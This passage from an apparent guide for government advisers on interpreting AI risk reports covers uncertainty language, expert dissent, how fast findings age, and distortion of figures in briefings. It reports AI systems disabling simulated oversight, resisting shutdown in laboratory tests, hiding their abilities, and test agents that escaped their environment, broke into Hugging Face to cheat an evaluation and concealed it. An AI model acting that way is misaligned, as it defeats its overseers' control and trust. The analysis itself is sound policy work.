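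The scale works only if readers take the words as the authors intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, who read 13 sentences based on the climate panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with it. One group saw only the sentences, while another could open the official definitions at any time. The table shows how many people in these two groups gave a range wholly within the official one.

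| Term | Official meaning | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not in the test | Not in the test |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 8% | 16% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | 40% | 42% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not in the test | Not in the test |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5% | 8% |
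| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not in the test | Not in the test |

The test was strict, since someone who took "likely" to mean 60–90% counted as only partly right. But even with the definitions one click away, 52% of people gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%. Some of the confusion probably came from the wording of the sentences, since three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in the statement that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. This does not explain the results for "very likely".

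Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. Budescu and his colleagues later repeated the test in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%. A minister who makes the same mistake will think there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the intended chance was at most 10%.

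Printing numbers beside the words helps readers interpret them. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that readers who saw both distinguished the terms more clearly and came closer to the official meanings, whatever their political or environmental views. In the later international study, the numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Still, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of the people who saw the numbers gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some readers may have let their own opinions of the climate influence their answers.

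Budescu (2016) also proposed that the climate panel narrow a range when the evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)". This would address another weakness, that "likely" officially covers both a 67% chance and a 99% chance. The lesson for advisers is to put the number next to the word every time, because few readers will benefit from a key at the front of the document.

### How the AI reports word their doubts

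The AI reports mostly describe uncertainty in ordinary words. When the interim safety report came out in 2024, experts disagreed even about what existing AI could do, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The table traces two contested subjects from the interim report to the UN panel's report.

| Document | Loss of control | Pace of progress |
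|---|---|---|
| Interim safety report, May 2024 | Experts differ on how likely it is | Experts differ on how capabilities will develop |
| First full safety report, January 2025 | Broad consensus that existing AI lacks the necessary capabilities; wide disagreement about the next several years | Experts disagree; slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress all have supporters |
| Second full safety report, February 2026 | Existing AI still lacks the necessary capabilities, though models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests | It is "plausible" that progress will slow, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically" |
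| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | Reliable methods of keeping control are "lacking" | Improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" |

On loss of control, the first full report is the best model for an adviser. In it, Bengio separated the present from the future, stated what experts agreed on, and described the main positions on the rest. Unlike the other three entries, the UN panel's sentence is about methods of control. A reader who treated the four entries as a trend would conclude that experts had changed their minds about the danger, which the wording does not show.

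The wording on the pace of progress also changed, though less noticeably. In 2025 Bengio attributed the different expectations to different experts. In the summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call three paths "plausible" without attributing them to anyone. A minister can no longer tell whether experts disagree or most of them are unsure. The three paths also cover almost every possible outcome, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could show the sentence to be wrong. A government would plan differently if the writers gave a slowdown a 60% chance than if they gave it 5%.

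Bengio writes in his foreword that the new edition uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make the possible outcomes more specific. This is an improvement because a forecast comes with a number and a group of people who gave it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI records disagreement well when it has figures. On the economy, it cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5–7% higher over the same period, and in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel attributes these differences to assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks. It gives no comparable range of views on whether people will be able to control advanced AI.

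The panel also gives seven examples of areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. Control of AI agents is not among them. The omission may mean little, since these are only examples, but a reader could reasonably infer that the panel's members are more confident about control than about jobs.

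### The UN panel's endorsement clause

A panel uses an endorsement clause to state how far its members support the text. In its clause, the UN panel claims a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members then affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, described a rule that sounds stricter. According to The National, she said the panel had deliberately been cautious and had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. She may have meant that most of the 40 members had to accept the finding, or that they had to believe most scientists would. Under either rule, the report leaves out a claim that splits the panel evenly, and readers cannot tell that anyone raised it.

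Tucker and colleagues mainly object that the panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but, they think, smoothed the disagreement over. They expect forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and they want the panel to present the competing positions with the basis for each and to use calibrated language. They misquote the clause, writing that no member "endorses every point", when it means only that members don't have to. The panel could have published the same clause even if its members agreed on everything. Their main objection still stands, because readers can't find out whether the members did agree.

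There is a good case for the clause. Suppose a report contains 100 findings, and each member has a 95% chance of accepting any one of them, independently of the rest. The chance that a given member accepts all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so probably none of the 40 members could honestly sign the whole report. Without the clause, each member would have a veto, and the panel would have to soften or cut any finding that even one member rejected. With it, the panel can publish a sharp finding that 38 members accept. The clause also gives some protection to a member whose government dislikes a finding.

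The safety report commits its writers to even less than the UN members' statement that they broadly agree. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Read literally, this does not commit any of them to believing any part of the report.

The UN clause protects members well but is a poor record of agreement, because it applies equally to every sentence. The panel could keep it and add a count of members' responses to each headline finding. Members could mark ten findings "accept", "accept with reservations" or "reject" in an anonymous online form in perhaps an hour. Readers would then know which findings members had reservations about.

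### Whether consensus writing hides the extremes

In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the climate panel's pursuit of consensus had led it to play down the most serious possibilities. Their main example was the panel's projection that sea level would rise 18–59 cm by the 2090s. This range left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models of the time could not simulate, even though it was the process most likely to cause a very large rise. A planner who took 59 cm as the upper limit when designing a sea wall would not have allowed for that process.

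Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Oppenheimer and another colleague generalised the argument in 2013. They compared earlier projections with what had happened since and suggested that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They traced this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism. Scientists may lose colleagues' respect if they predict a disaster that does not happen, but those who underestimate one have usually made the same mistake as many of their colleagues.

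One reply is that the 2007 assessment stated the exclusion openly and had no published basis for putting a number on it. That is a fair defence of its honesty, though people who quote a range often leave out its caveats. A second reply is that the climate panel has also overestimated. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, and the world warmed more slowly, partly because emissions of some gases were lower than it had assumed. A list of underestimates does not establish a bias unless somebody has looked just as hard for overestimates.

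The climate panel later showed that a consensus text can include extremes. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and reported separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Mastrandrea and colleagues had asked for this kind of information because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. They also warned that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors stay too close to figures in earlier editions. They suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussion, as Delphi panels routinely do.

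AI panels may face the same pressure towards caution, but the choice of members could have the opposite effect, because people who study a danger tend to be more worried about it than their colleagues. The two effects can cancel out. Suppose the median researcher gives some catastrophe a 5% chance, the median panel member gives it 20%, and the panel's agreed text implies about 8%. The text is close to the view of the field only because drafting happened to offset most of the increase from selection. Outsiders could separate the effects only if they had the members' private estimates from before drafting began.

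Caution seems to have been the stronger influence on assessments of the pace of progress. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and new results overtook the first safety report before it was published. The evidence on loss of control is mixed. Ressa's rule should have kept out anything too speculative, but the UN panel worded its finding on control most starkly in the executive summary, where it called methods "lacking". Near the back of the report, it called them only "underdeveloped". If drafting had followed the pattern Brysse and her colleagues described, the summary would have been milder. One sentence is weak evidence, but advisers should not assume that the truth is worse than an AI panel's text.

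### Three kinds of disagreement

A record of dissent is much more useful if it includes the kind of disagreement. Experts may disagree about the facts, the meaning of a word, or what matters most, and a government that picks the wrong remedy for a disagreement will waste time. The examples in the table all concern AI agents.

| Kind | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Whether monitoring that works on existing agents will work on more capable ones | A test that both sides accept in advance, with their predictions on record |
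| Definitional | Whether a method that fails once in 1,000 tasks is "reliable" | A written threshold, after which the experts answer again |
| Value-based | How much risk to accept in return for the benefits of autonomous agents | A choice by ministers, with the consequences of each option set out |

The definitional example could easily be mistaken for a factual one. An expert who has a single user in mind may find one failure in 1,000 tasks acceptable. Another, thinking of a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day, may find the same rate unacceptable because it means 1,000 failures a day. They agree about the method's performance, so measuring it again would not settle their disagreement. An adviser can check for this kind of disagreement by asking both experts to predict the same measurement and seeing whether their predictions match.

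Many real disputes, including the one over open models, combine all three kinds. The UN panel notes that downloadable models let a country keep sensitive data at home and that the developer cannot cut off access. But the developer also cannot monitor how people use these models or intervene when someone misuses them. How much this lack of oversight adds to the danger is a factual question. What "open" means is a matter of definition, and the panel distinguishes models with downloadable weights from those whose training data or whole development process is also public. Whether national independence is worth some extra risk is a value judgement, so a ministry that commissioned a study of "the risks of open models" could wait a year for the results and still have to make a political choice.

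### A model entry

The table illustrates how an adviser could have recorded the UN panel's finding on control when the report came out. The rating of the evidence is the adviser's own.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" |
| Source | UN panel of 40 members, preliminary report, 1 July 2026 |
| Scope | Methods of control only; the panel gives no probability of losing control and does not define "reliable" |
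| Evidence | Medium: in laboratories, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and leading systems increasingly recognise when they are in a test |
| Level of agreement | The panel claims "broad consensus" on the whole report and gives no count for this finding |
| Confidence | The panel assigns none |
| Dissent and its reason | The panel reports none. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, one group of experts saw AI as a tool people can control, but he did not ask them about this claim |
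| Evidence cut-off | The panel gives no date, but cites a news report from 1 June 2026 |
| Trigger for review | An independent test in which a control method meets a stated standard; a confirmed case outside a laboratory in which operators could not stop an agent; a new brief or report from the panel |

Quoting the exact words matters because the panel words the claim in three ways. It uses "lacking" and "underdeveloped", and it also lists keeping agents controllable among several "unsolved problems". Underdeveloped methods exist and may sometimes work, so a sceptic could accept that wording but reject the wording in the summary.

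The evidence is weaker than the firm wording suggests. The panel's only source for calling the methods underdeveloped is a 2015 paper on designing AI systems that accept correction. That paper predates all of today's language models, so it cannot show which methods were available in 2026. The panel gives more relevant evidence elsewhere, including its observation that existing oversight is poor at catching models that hide their abilities or intentions, but these are examples of failure. Showing that no reliable method exists would require a review of the available methods against a stated standard, and the panel cites none for this finding. Another adviser could reasonably rate the evidence "limited".

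Ressa put the point differently to reporters, saying that "no expert today can promise" that the most advanced systems will follow instructions. Far more specialists would accept that statement, since engineers can rarely promise that a complex system will never fail. If an adviser recorded her words instead of the report's, the record would show wider agreement, but on a claim from which a minister would learn much less.

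It is better to state in the agreement field that nobody outside the panel knows how many members accepted the finding, because the next reader may then ask the panel for the count. An adviser will be more tempted to enter a rating here than in any other field, because Ressa's account of the rule suggests that most members accepted the finding and "high agreement" would look tidier.

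## Keeping the record current

The adviser's July 2026 entry on the UN panel's finding about control listed three events that should prompt a review. One of them occurred in September, when the panel released a new publication. Other findings go out of date without a single event, because the technology they describe keeps changing, so a ministry needs some idea of how long it can keep quoting them.

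### How fast a summary ages

If a quantity doubles every *D* months, it doubles *L*/*D* times in *L* months. A figure based on evidence *L* months old is then too low by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

The UN panel's preliminary report estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table applies the formula to both ends of that range.

| Age of the evidence | Error if the doubling time is 4 months | Error if it is 7 months |
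|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 years | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

An adviser can roughly correct a figure that is six months old, but not one that is five years old, because by then the two columns differ too much and the trend has probably changed.

The formula also shows how often to revise a figure. Keeping it within a factor of two requires an update at least once per doubling time, which here means every four to seven months, so an annual report is too infrequent. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for the second International AI Safety Report, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The evidence was therefore already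 two months old at publication. If the next edition appears a year later, that evidence will be 14 months old by then, and a figure that doubles at this rate will be out by a factor of 4 to 11.

One statement in that edition went out of date within weeks. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. If "reliably" means four times in five, the matching measure is METR's 80% time horizon, which had reached 1.5 hours by 20 April and 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. The May figure is about six times the published one, just over five months after the cut-off. The formula would have predicted 50 to 75 minutes. It describes an average trend, and a single strong model can far exceed it.

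Other statements in the same report have lasted better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and by July UN News (2026) put the figure for conversational AI at over one billion. The older figure is out of date but still true, because the writers gave it as a minimum. They also reported no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers. In November a panel convened by Stanford University revisited the subject using data up to June 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. But a study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people and no extra unemployment, and Danish data showed no effect on earnings or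 hours. An adviser could therefore have quoted the February wording on jobs all year without misleading anyone.

A ministry can save a lot of work by giving each finding its own review date. Capability figures need checking every few months, while labour market findings can probably wait a year.

### Annual editions, updates and briefs

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the safety report was adding shorter Key Updates because a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed about a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

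In the second update, a short document, Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. They also found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. An adviser who had only the January 2025 report would have known neither fact. The February edition repeats the figure of 12 companies, so the update was partly an early release of material from the next report.

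Thirteen people wrote the second update, compared with 33 for the full edition, and the chair is ultimately responsible for both texts. The update's contributors include the governments' advisory panel and 23 senior advisers, but it lists no companies or civil society groups as reviewers. Using fewer writers and reviewers is sensible for a document on a narrow subject, although companies might have had useful corrections to a text about their own safeguards.

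The timing was less successful. Readers waited more than eight months after the January 2025 report for any update, then received two updates and a new edition in under four months. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the first update a bridge to the 2026 edition, but most of the time between editions had passed when the update appeared. Two evenly spaced updates would have cut the longest wait to about four months. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *First key update* (2025) still described the October update as the first of two when officials last revised it on 1 June 2026.

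In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI undertook to update the report throughout the year and to publish thematic briefs as developments arose. The panel says its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Unless the panel numbers the versions of the preliminary report, two ministries could cite it and be quoting different texts.

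Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is at the other extreme, reporting every five years. The first report appeared on 1 September 2016 (AI100, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, 2021) and the third on 10 November 2026. A standing committee commissions each report from a new study panel, most recently one led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. The panel answers 12 standing questions and compares its answers with those of the 2021 panel (Smith, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, 2026).

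The 2026 report was fairly current when it was published. It included the employment data from June and an incident that OpenAI confirmed in July, so its newest evidence was about four months old. But it will be the latest in its series until 2031, and by 2029 it will be too old to use as a description of what AI can do. Between reports, Stanford publishes annual data in the AI Index, which grew out of AI100. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition.

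One advantage of the long interval is that it exposes old mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) reports that Wooldridge's team went back to the 2021 predictions and asked why people in the field had underestimated how far they could improve AI by training larger models on more data. Writers who replace their report every year have little reason to look back that far.

| Form | What triggers it | Who signs off | How long it takes |
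|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report, full edition | The calendar, with publication just before an AI summit | The chair | About a year from the start of planning; two months from the evidence cut-off |
| Key Update | The writers' judgement that developments cannot wait | The chair | The first came more than eight months after the report it updated |
| UN annual report | The date of the Global Dialogue | The panel | About three months for the preliminary report |
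| UN thematic brief | An emerging or fast-moving issue | The panel, without UN approval | About two months from OpenAI's confirmation of the incident for the first one |
| AI100 report | Five years since the last one | A study panel, which a standing committee commissions | About four months from the newest evidence |

### The UN panel's first thematic brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and they concealed what they did. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI confirmed the breach, the UN panel published a brief on it as an "advance unedited version".

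*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, reports that three factors had combined in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Researchers had long warned that this combination could lead to loss of control. People stopped this incident, but the panel did not find that reassuring, because later agents may be more capable, harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity.

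The panel offered two explanations for the incident. The "default interpretation" is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. A government that accepts only the first explanation will ask for better-secured test environments, but if it accepts the second, it will also want changes to how companies train agents. The incident is good evidence for the first explanation. It also supports the second, but one case cannot show how often training produces such behaviour.

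The panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It kept its account of what had happened separate from its discussion of possible futures. This restraint is the best feature of the brief, because an adviser can accept the account without accepting any particular forecast. The press release is less restrained. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a large claim to base mainly on one incident, although the panel did consider the incident alongside wider research on agents.

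The brief also changed the evidence behind the July finding. At that time, the panel's examples of AI systems breaking safety instructions came from laboratories, as Rudaw reported. After September, there was evidence that such behaviour also occurred outside laboratories. A single case is enough to show this, but not to estimate how often it happens.

The brief and the safety report define "loss of control" differently, so someone comparing them could easily conclude that experts had reversed their position. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause loss of control, which they defined as leaving no clear way to regain it. In September the panel, with Bengio as co-chair, applied the term whenever people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The September definition is easier to meet. OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions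 and people then stopped them, so the incident could count under that definition without meeting the February one. An adviser who records both statements should copy out both definitions.

Publishing quickly left less time for review, though outsiders cannot tell how much less. In UN usage, "advance unedited" means that the organisation's editors have not yet gone through a text, and the label does not indicate whether anyone checked the science. The panel named no outside reviewers in its press release. On the day the brief came out, António Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. By then it was too late to correct any mistakes they found before publication.

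There are small signs of haste. The press release repeats a sentence in its quotation from one panel member. In the Spanish account in ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the panel calls the agents' conduct malicious but also refers to a lack of humanlike awareness, emotion and moral understanding. An outside reviewer might have asked how conduct can be malicious without any of those, though the problem may come from the translation.

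The diplomatic calendar explains better than the pace of AI why the panel did not wait a little longer to publish. World leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly, and 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI on the day the brief appeared. A brief published in October would have come too late for both. Two more weeks would have made a figure that doubles every four to seven months only 5–8% more out of date, and having several outside specialists read the draft would have been worth that delay. The panel could still limit the drawbacks of publishing so quickly by releasing an edited version with a list of every change to the findings.

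### Living reviews in medicine

Medical researchers have a more systematic method for keeping a summary current. An ordinary systematic review collects all the studies on one question up to a certain date, so it goes out of date as new studies appear. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 such reviews to see when new evidence would have changed their results in an important way. Half lasted at least five and a half years, but 15% needed an update within a year, and 7% were out of date when published.

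This is partly because the work takes so long. Rohit Borah and colleagues (2017) examined 195 medical reviews that researchers had registered in advance. The average review had five authors and included only about 3% of the studies its searches found. It took 67 weeks to complete and publish. If a review of AI's ability to complete software tasks took that long and searched the literature in its first week, its findings would be off by a factor of 5 to 15 when it was published.

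A living review is a literature review that researchers keep current by searching for new studies and revising the text on a set schedule or when a set trigger occurs. Julian Elliott, an Australian physician, and colleagues proposed the format in 2014 and later set three conditions for using it. The question must matter for a decision, the existing evidence must leave the answer uncertain, and new studies that could change the answer must be likely. Most medical questions don't meet all three conditions, so an occasional update is enough for them.

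The authors decide in advance how often they will search, usually every month, and what they will do with the results. If a search finds nothing relevant, they update only the date of the last search. If it finds a small study that could not alter the conclusion, they may list it and wait. If it finds a large study that could alter the conclusion, they run a new analysis and publish a new version.

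Living reviews need rules for when to change their conclusions because frequent checking creates false alarms. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test the accumulating data at the usual 5% level of significance. If they look once, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the chance rises to about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. Reviewers can demand stronger evidence at each look, or base conclusions on the size and certainty of an effect and pay less attention to whether it has just become statistically significant.

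Each version of a living review has its own date and a note of what changed, and readers can still consult the old versions. The authors stop updating the review and explain why when the answer is secure, the question no longer matters, or new studies stop appearing.

The World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs shows how quickly expert advice can be updated. On 15 October 2020, researchers running a large international trial released results showing that the antiviral remdesivir had little or no benefit for hospital patients. On 20 November, five weeks later, the WHO advised against using it for them. In April 2022, after a newer trial, the WHO suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of ending up in hospital. The version history shows that the two recommendations concerned different patients. Without it, someone who saw only the headlines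 would think the WHO had reversed itself. To respond within five weeks, the WHO needed a standing group of experts and staff who were already at work when the results came out.

### What would carry over to AI

The administrative parts of a living review would be easy to apply to AI risk. A panel can publish the date of its last search, number its versions and keep the old ones online. Elliott's three conditions also apply. The question of whether people can keep control of AI agents qualifies because it matters for decisions, is uncertain, and attracts new evidence every month. The question of whether a convincing photograph or recording can be fake doesn't qualify, because the AI100 panel concluded that AI has ended the assumption that such evidence is inherently trustworthy, and another search is unlikely to change that conclusion. An adviser could stop updating that entry and spend the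 time on something else.

Averaging results across studies, as medical reviews do, would work badly for AI. A drug is the same molecule in 2020 and 2026, so each new trial adds to what doctors know about it, but AI models change within months. If ten studies find that older models fail at a task and one finds that a new model succeeds, the average suggests that AI usually fails, even though the newest model can already do the task. Reviewers of AI evidence would have to record which model each study tested and drop old results from any statement about current systems.

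Medical researchers register their trials in advance, so a review team can see which results are due and notice if any are never published. AI has no comparable register of tests. Much of the evidence comes from companies that decide what to release and when, and some of the most important evidence comes from incidents. A monthly search of journals would have found nothing about the Hugging Face incident in July. An AI review therefore needs a list of events that trigger an immediate check, in addition to its schedule.

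The rule for changing a conclusion should depend on the type of claim. A panel could require results from two independent groups before revising a claim about how often something happens, since a single surprising result may come from a flaw in the test. One well-documented case is enough to overturn a claim that something has never happened. The table shows how an adviser could have applied these rules to the July entry on control.

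| Field | July 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking | Unchanged |
| Evidence | Medium; laboratory cases | Still medium; adds one case in a real system |
| Definition of loss of control | None recorded | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |
| Probability of losing control | The panel gave none | The panel declined to predict severe loss of control |
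| Reason for the change | First version | The panel's thematic brief of 21 September |

Another trigger on the July list was a confirmed case outside a laboratory in which operators could not stop an agent. The incident did not meet this trigger, because people stopped the agents. Without a trigger written down beforehand, an adviser who already thought AI was uncontrollable could have treated the incident as proof, and a sceptical one could have dismissed it as a security lapse.

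A small ministry can maintain such a record without a research team. Checking 20 entries every four months, at an hour each, takes 60 hours a year, plus time for any checks the triggers prompt. A panel that searches and assesses the literature itself would need permanent staff.

### Whether experts have changed their minds

Two surveys of expert opinion can give different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because the organisers may have asked different people or worded the questions differently. In the imaginary panel below, 100 experts estimate the chance of some catastrophe, first in 2026 and again in 2028.

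| Group | Mean in 2026 | Mean in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 experts who answered both times | 10% | 12% |
| 40 who left after 2026 | 10% | – |
| 40 who joined in 2028 | – | 22% |
| Whole panel | 10% | 16% |

The headline figures would show expert concern rising from 10% to 16%, but concern among the people who answered twice rose by only two percentage points. If it would have risen by the same amount among those who left, the other four points came from replacing them with more worried people. An organiser can separate changes in opinion from changes in who responds only by keeping some of the same respondents, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel in monthly waves.

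Keeping the same panel for every survey would cause other problems. People who stay for years may be more interested in the subject than those who drop out, and answering the same questions repeatedly may affect what they think. A panel that never recruits also misses researchers who have just entered the field. A mixture of returning and new respondents works best, provided the organisers report the two groups separately.

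When a badly worded question has to change, the organisers can give the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the rest. If the old version gets 12% and the new one 20% in the same round, the eight-point gap comes from the wording, apart from sampling error. Later rounds can use the new version alone, and readers can still connect the two series.

A question's meaning can change over time even if its wording stays the same. "Do current AI systems pose a risk of loss of control?" refers to one set of systems in 2025 and another in 2026, so an expert could answer no and then yes without changing their mind about either set. Naming the systems or specifying a date would prevent this confusion.

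Forecasts for a fixed date also need care, because the time left gets shorter. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, about five years away. If the chance is the same each year, that is 4.7% a year. If they are asked again at the end of 2027 and no catastrophe has happened, experts who hold the same view should answer 13.5%, because only three years are left. A newspaper would probably report that they had become less worried. To avoid this, the organisers could ask about both the original date and the next five years.

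People's answers also vary for no particular reason, especially if they think of a probability as "low" and have to choose between 5% and 10%. Organisers can measure this by asking a few dozen respondents the same question again after two weeks in which nothing important has happened. If individual answers typically shift by ten points in either direction, the average of 100 people will shift by about one point by chance, so a change of that size between surveys is not evidence that opinion has shifted.

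The two international reports have so far tracked changes in the evidence better than changes in their experts' views. AI100 repeats its questions, and Peter Stone, who chaired its standing committee in 2021, expected later panels to re-evaluate them every five years (Brown University, 2021). But each report has a new panel, so a different answer may reflect different people. The UN panel could track changes in views better, because its 40 members serve together until early 2029. If they rated the same ten findings anonymously in 2027 and 2028, any change in the ratings would come from the same people.

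The old answers have to remain public, with the exact wording, the date people answered and the number who did. The publication date is a poor substitute, since Grace's newest survey appeared about 21 months after researchers filled it in. Before relying on the next set of forecasts, a minister most needs to see the earlier ones that proved inaccurate, though organisers may be tempted to take those down.

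## How summaries reach advisers and stay available

Ministers rarely read assessment reports. They ask an official, who answers from a briefing that a colleague wrote from the executive summary. Each has to shorten the text and usually cuts the conditions and definitions first, so a finding that is correct and current in the expert report can be wrong by the time a minister hears it.

The second International AI Safety Report has about 130 pages of main text and a three-page executive summary. Bengio and colleagues gave cyberattacks seven pages in the full text and four sentences in the summary. Only one of the four contains a number, so officials will probably repeat that one.

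### One figure on its way to a minister

The number comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, seven teams entered automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws.

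DARPA first announced that it had planted 70 flaws, so the 54 found were 77% of the total. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that percentage as the finalists' joint result. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%. The table shows what happened to the finding next. Its last two rows are hypothetical but plausible.

| Stage | What it became | What changed |
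|---|---|---|
| DARPA, corrected | Seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) | – |
| Body of the cyber chapter | "One AI system" found 77% of the flaws "introduced by the competition organisers" | One system gets the credit for seven, and the percentage uses the old total |
| Key points at the head of the chapter | An AI agent found 77% of flaws "in real software" and ranked in the top 5% of over 400 teams | The organisers' part in planting the flaws is missing, and a ranking has appeared |
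| Executive summary | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws "present in real software" | The ranking is gone |
| Briefing | AI can find three quarters of the flaws in software | The competition is gone |
| Answer to the minister | An attacker with AI could find most of the holes in our systems | A test of defensive tools has become a forecast about attackers |

The most serious change is from planted flaws to flaws "present in real software". Organisers know how many flaws they planted, but nobody knows how many others the code contains, so the share of those that an AI system found is unknown. The seven teams also found 18 genuine flaws that the organisers had not planted. The summary omits that number, although it is closer to what a minister wants to know.

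The ranking among 400 teams matches a 2025 hacking contest between AI and human teams, which the non-profit Palisade Research ran with about 400 entrants. It can't come from this competition, because only seven automated systems played in the final. The two results were probably merged when the chapter was condensed.

The summary also left out limits that Bengio and colleagues gave in the chapter. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack without human help. The summary does keep the caveat that either attackers or defenders may benefit more.

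These mistakes got past a large team of specialists and several groups of reviewers, so officials should not assume that errors come only from careless briefing writers. The mistakes are not all exaggerations either, since the published percentage is lower than the correct one. Even DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly reports that the systems repaired 68% of the flaws they found. The 43 flaws they repaired were 80% of those found and 68% of those planted.

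An official can catch most such errors by tracing each number back to its source before a minister uses it. The climate panel makes this easier by printing the chapter and section after each finding in its Summary for Policymakers. The executive summary of the safety report has no references of this kind, so an official has to search the chapters for the matching passage. Adding the references would take the writers a day or two, and they would probably notice some errors while doing it.

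A sound answer to the minister is only slightly longer than the bad one: "In a US competition in 2025, seven AI-based systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real software. We don't know what share of the flaws in our own systems an attacker could find."

### When a summary turns into advice

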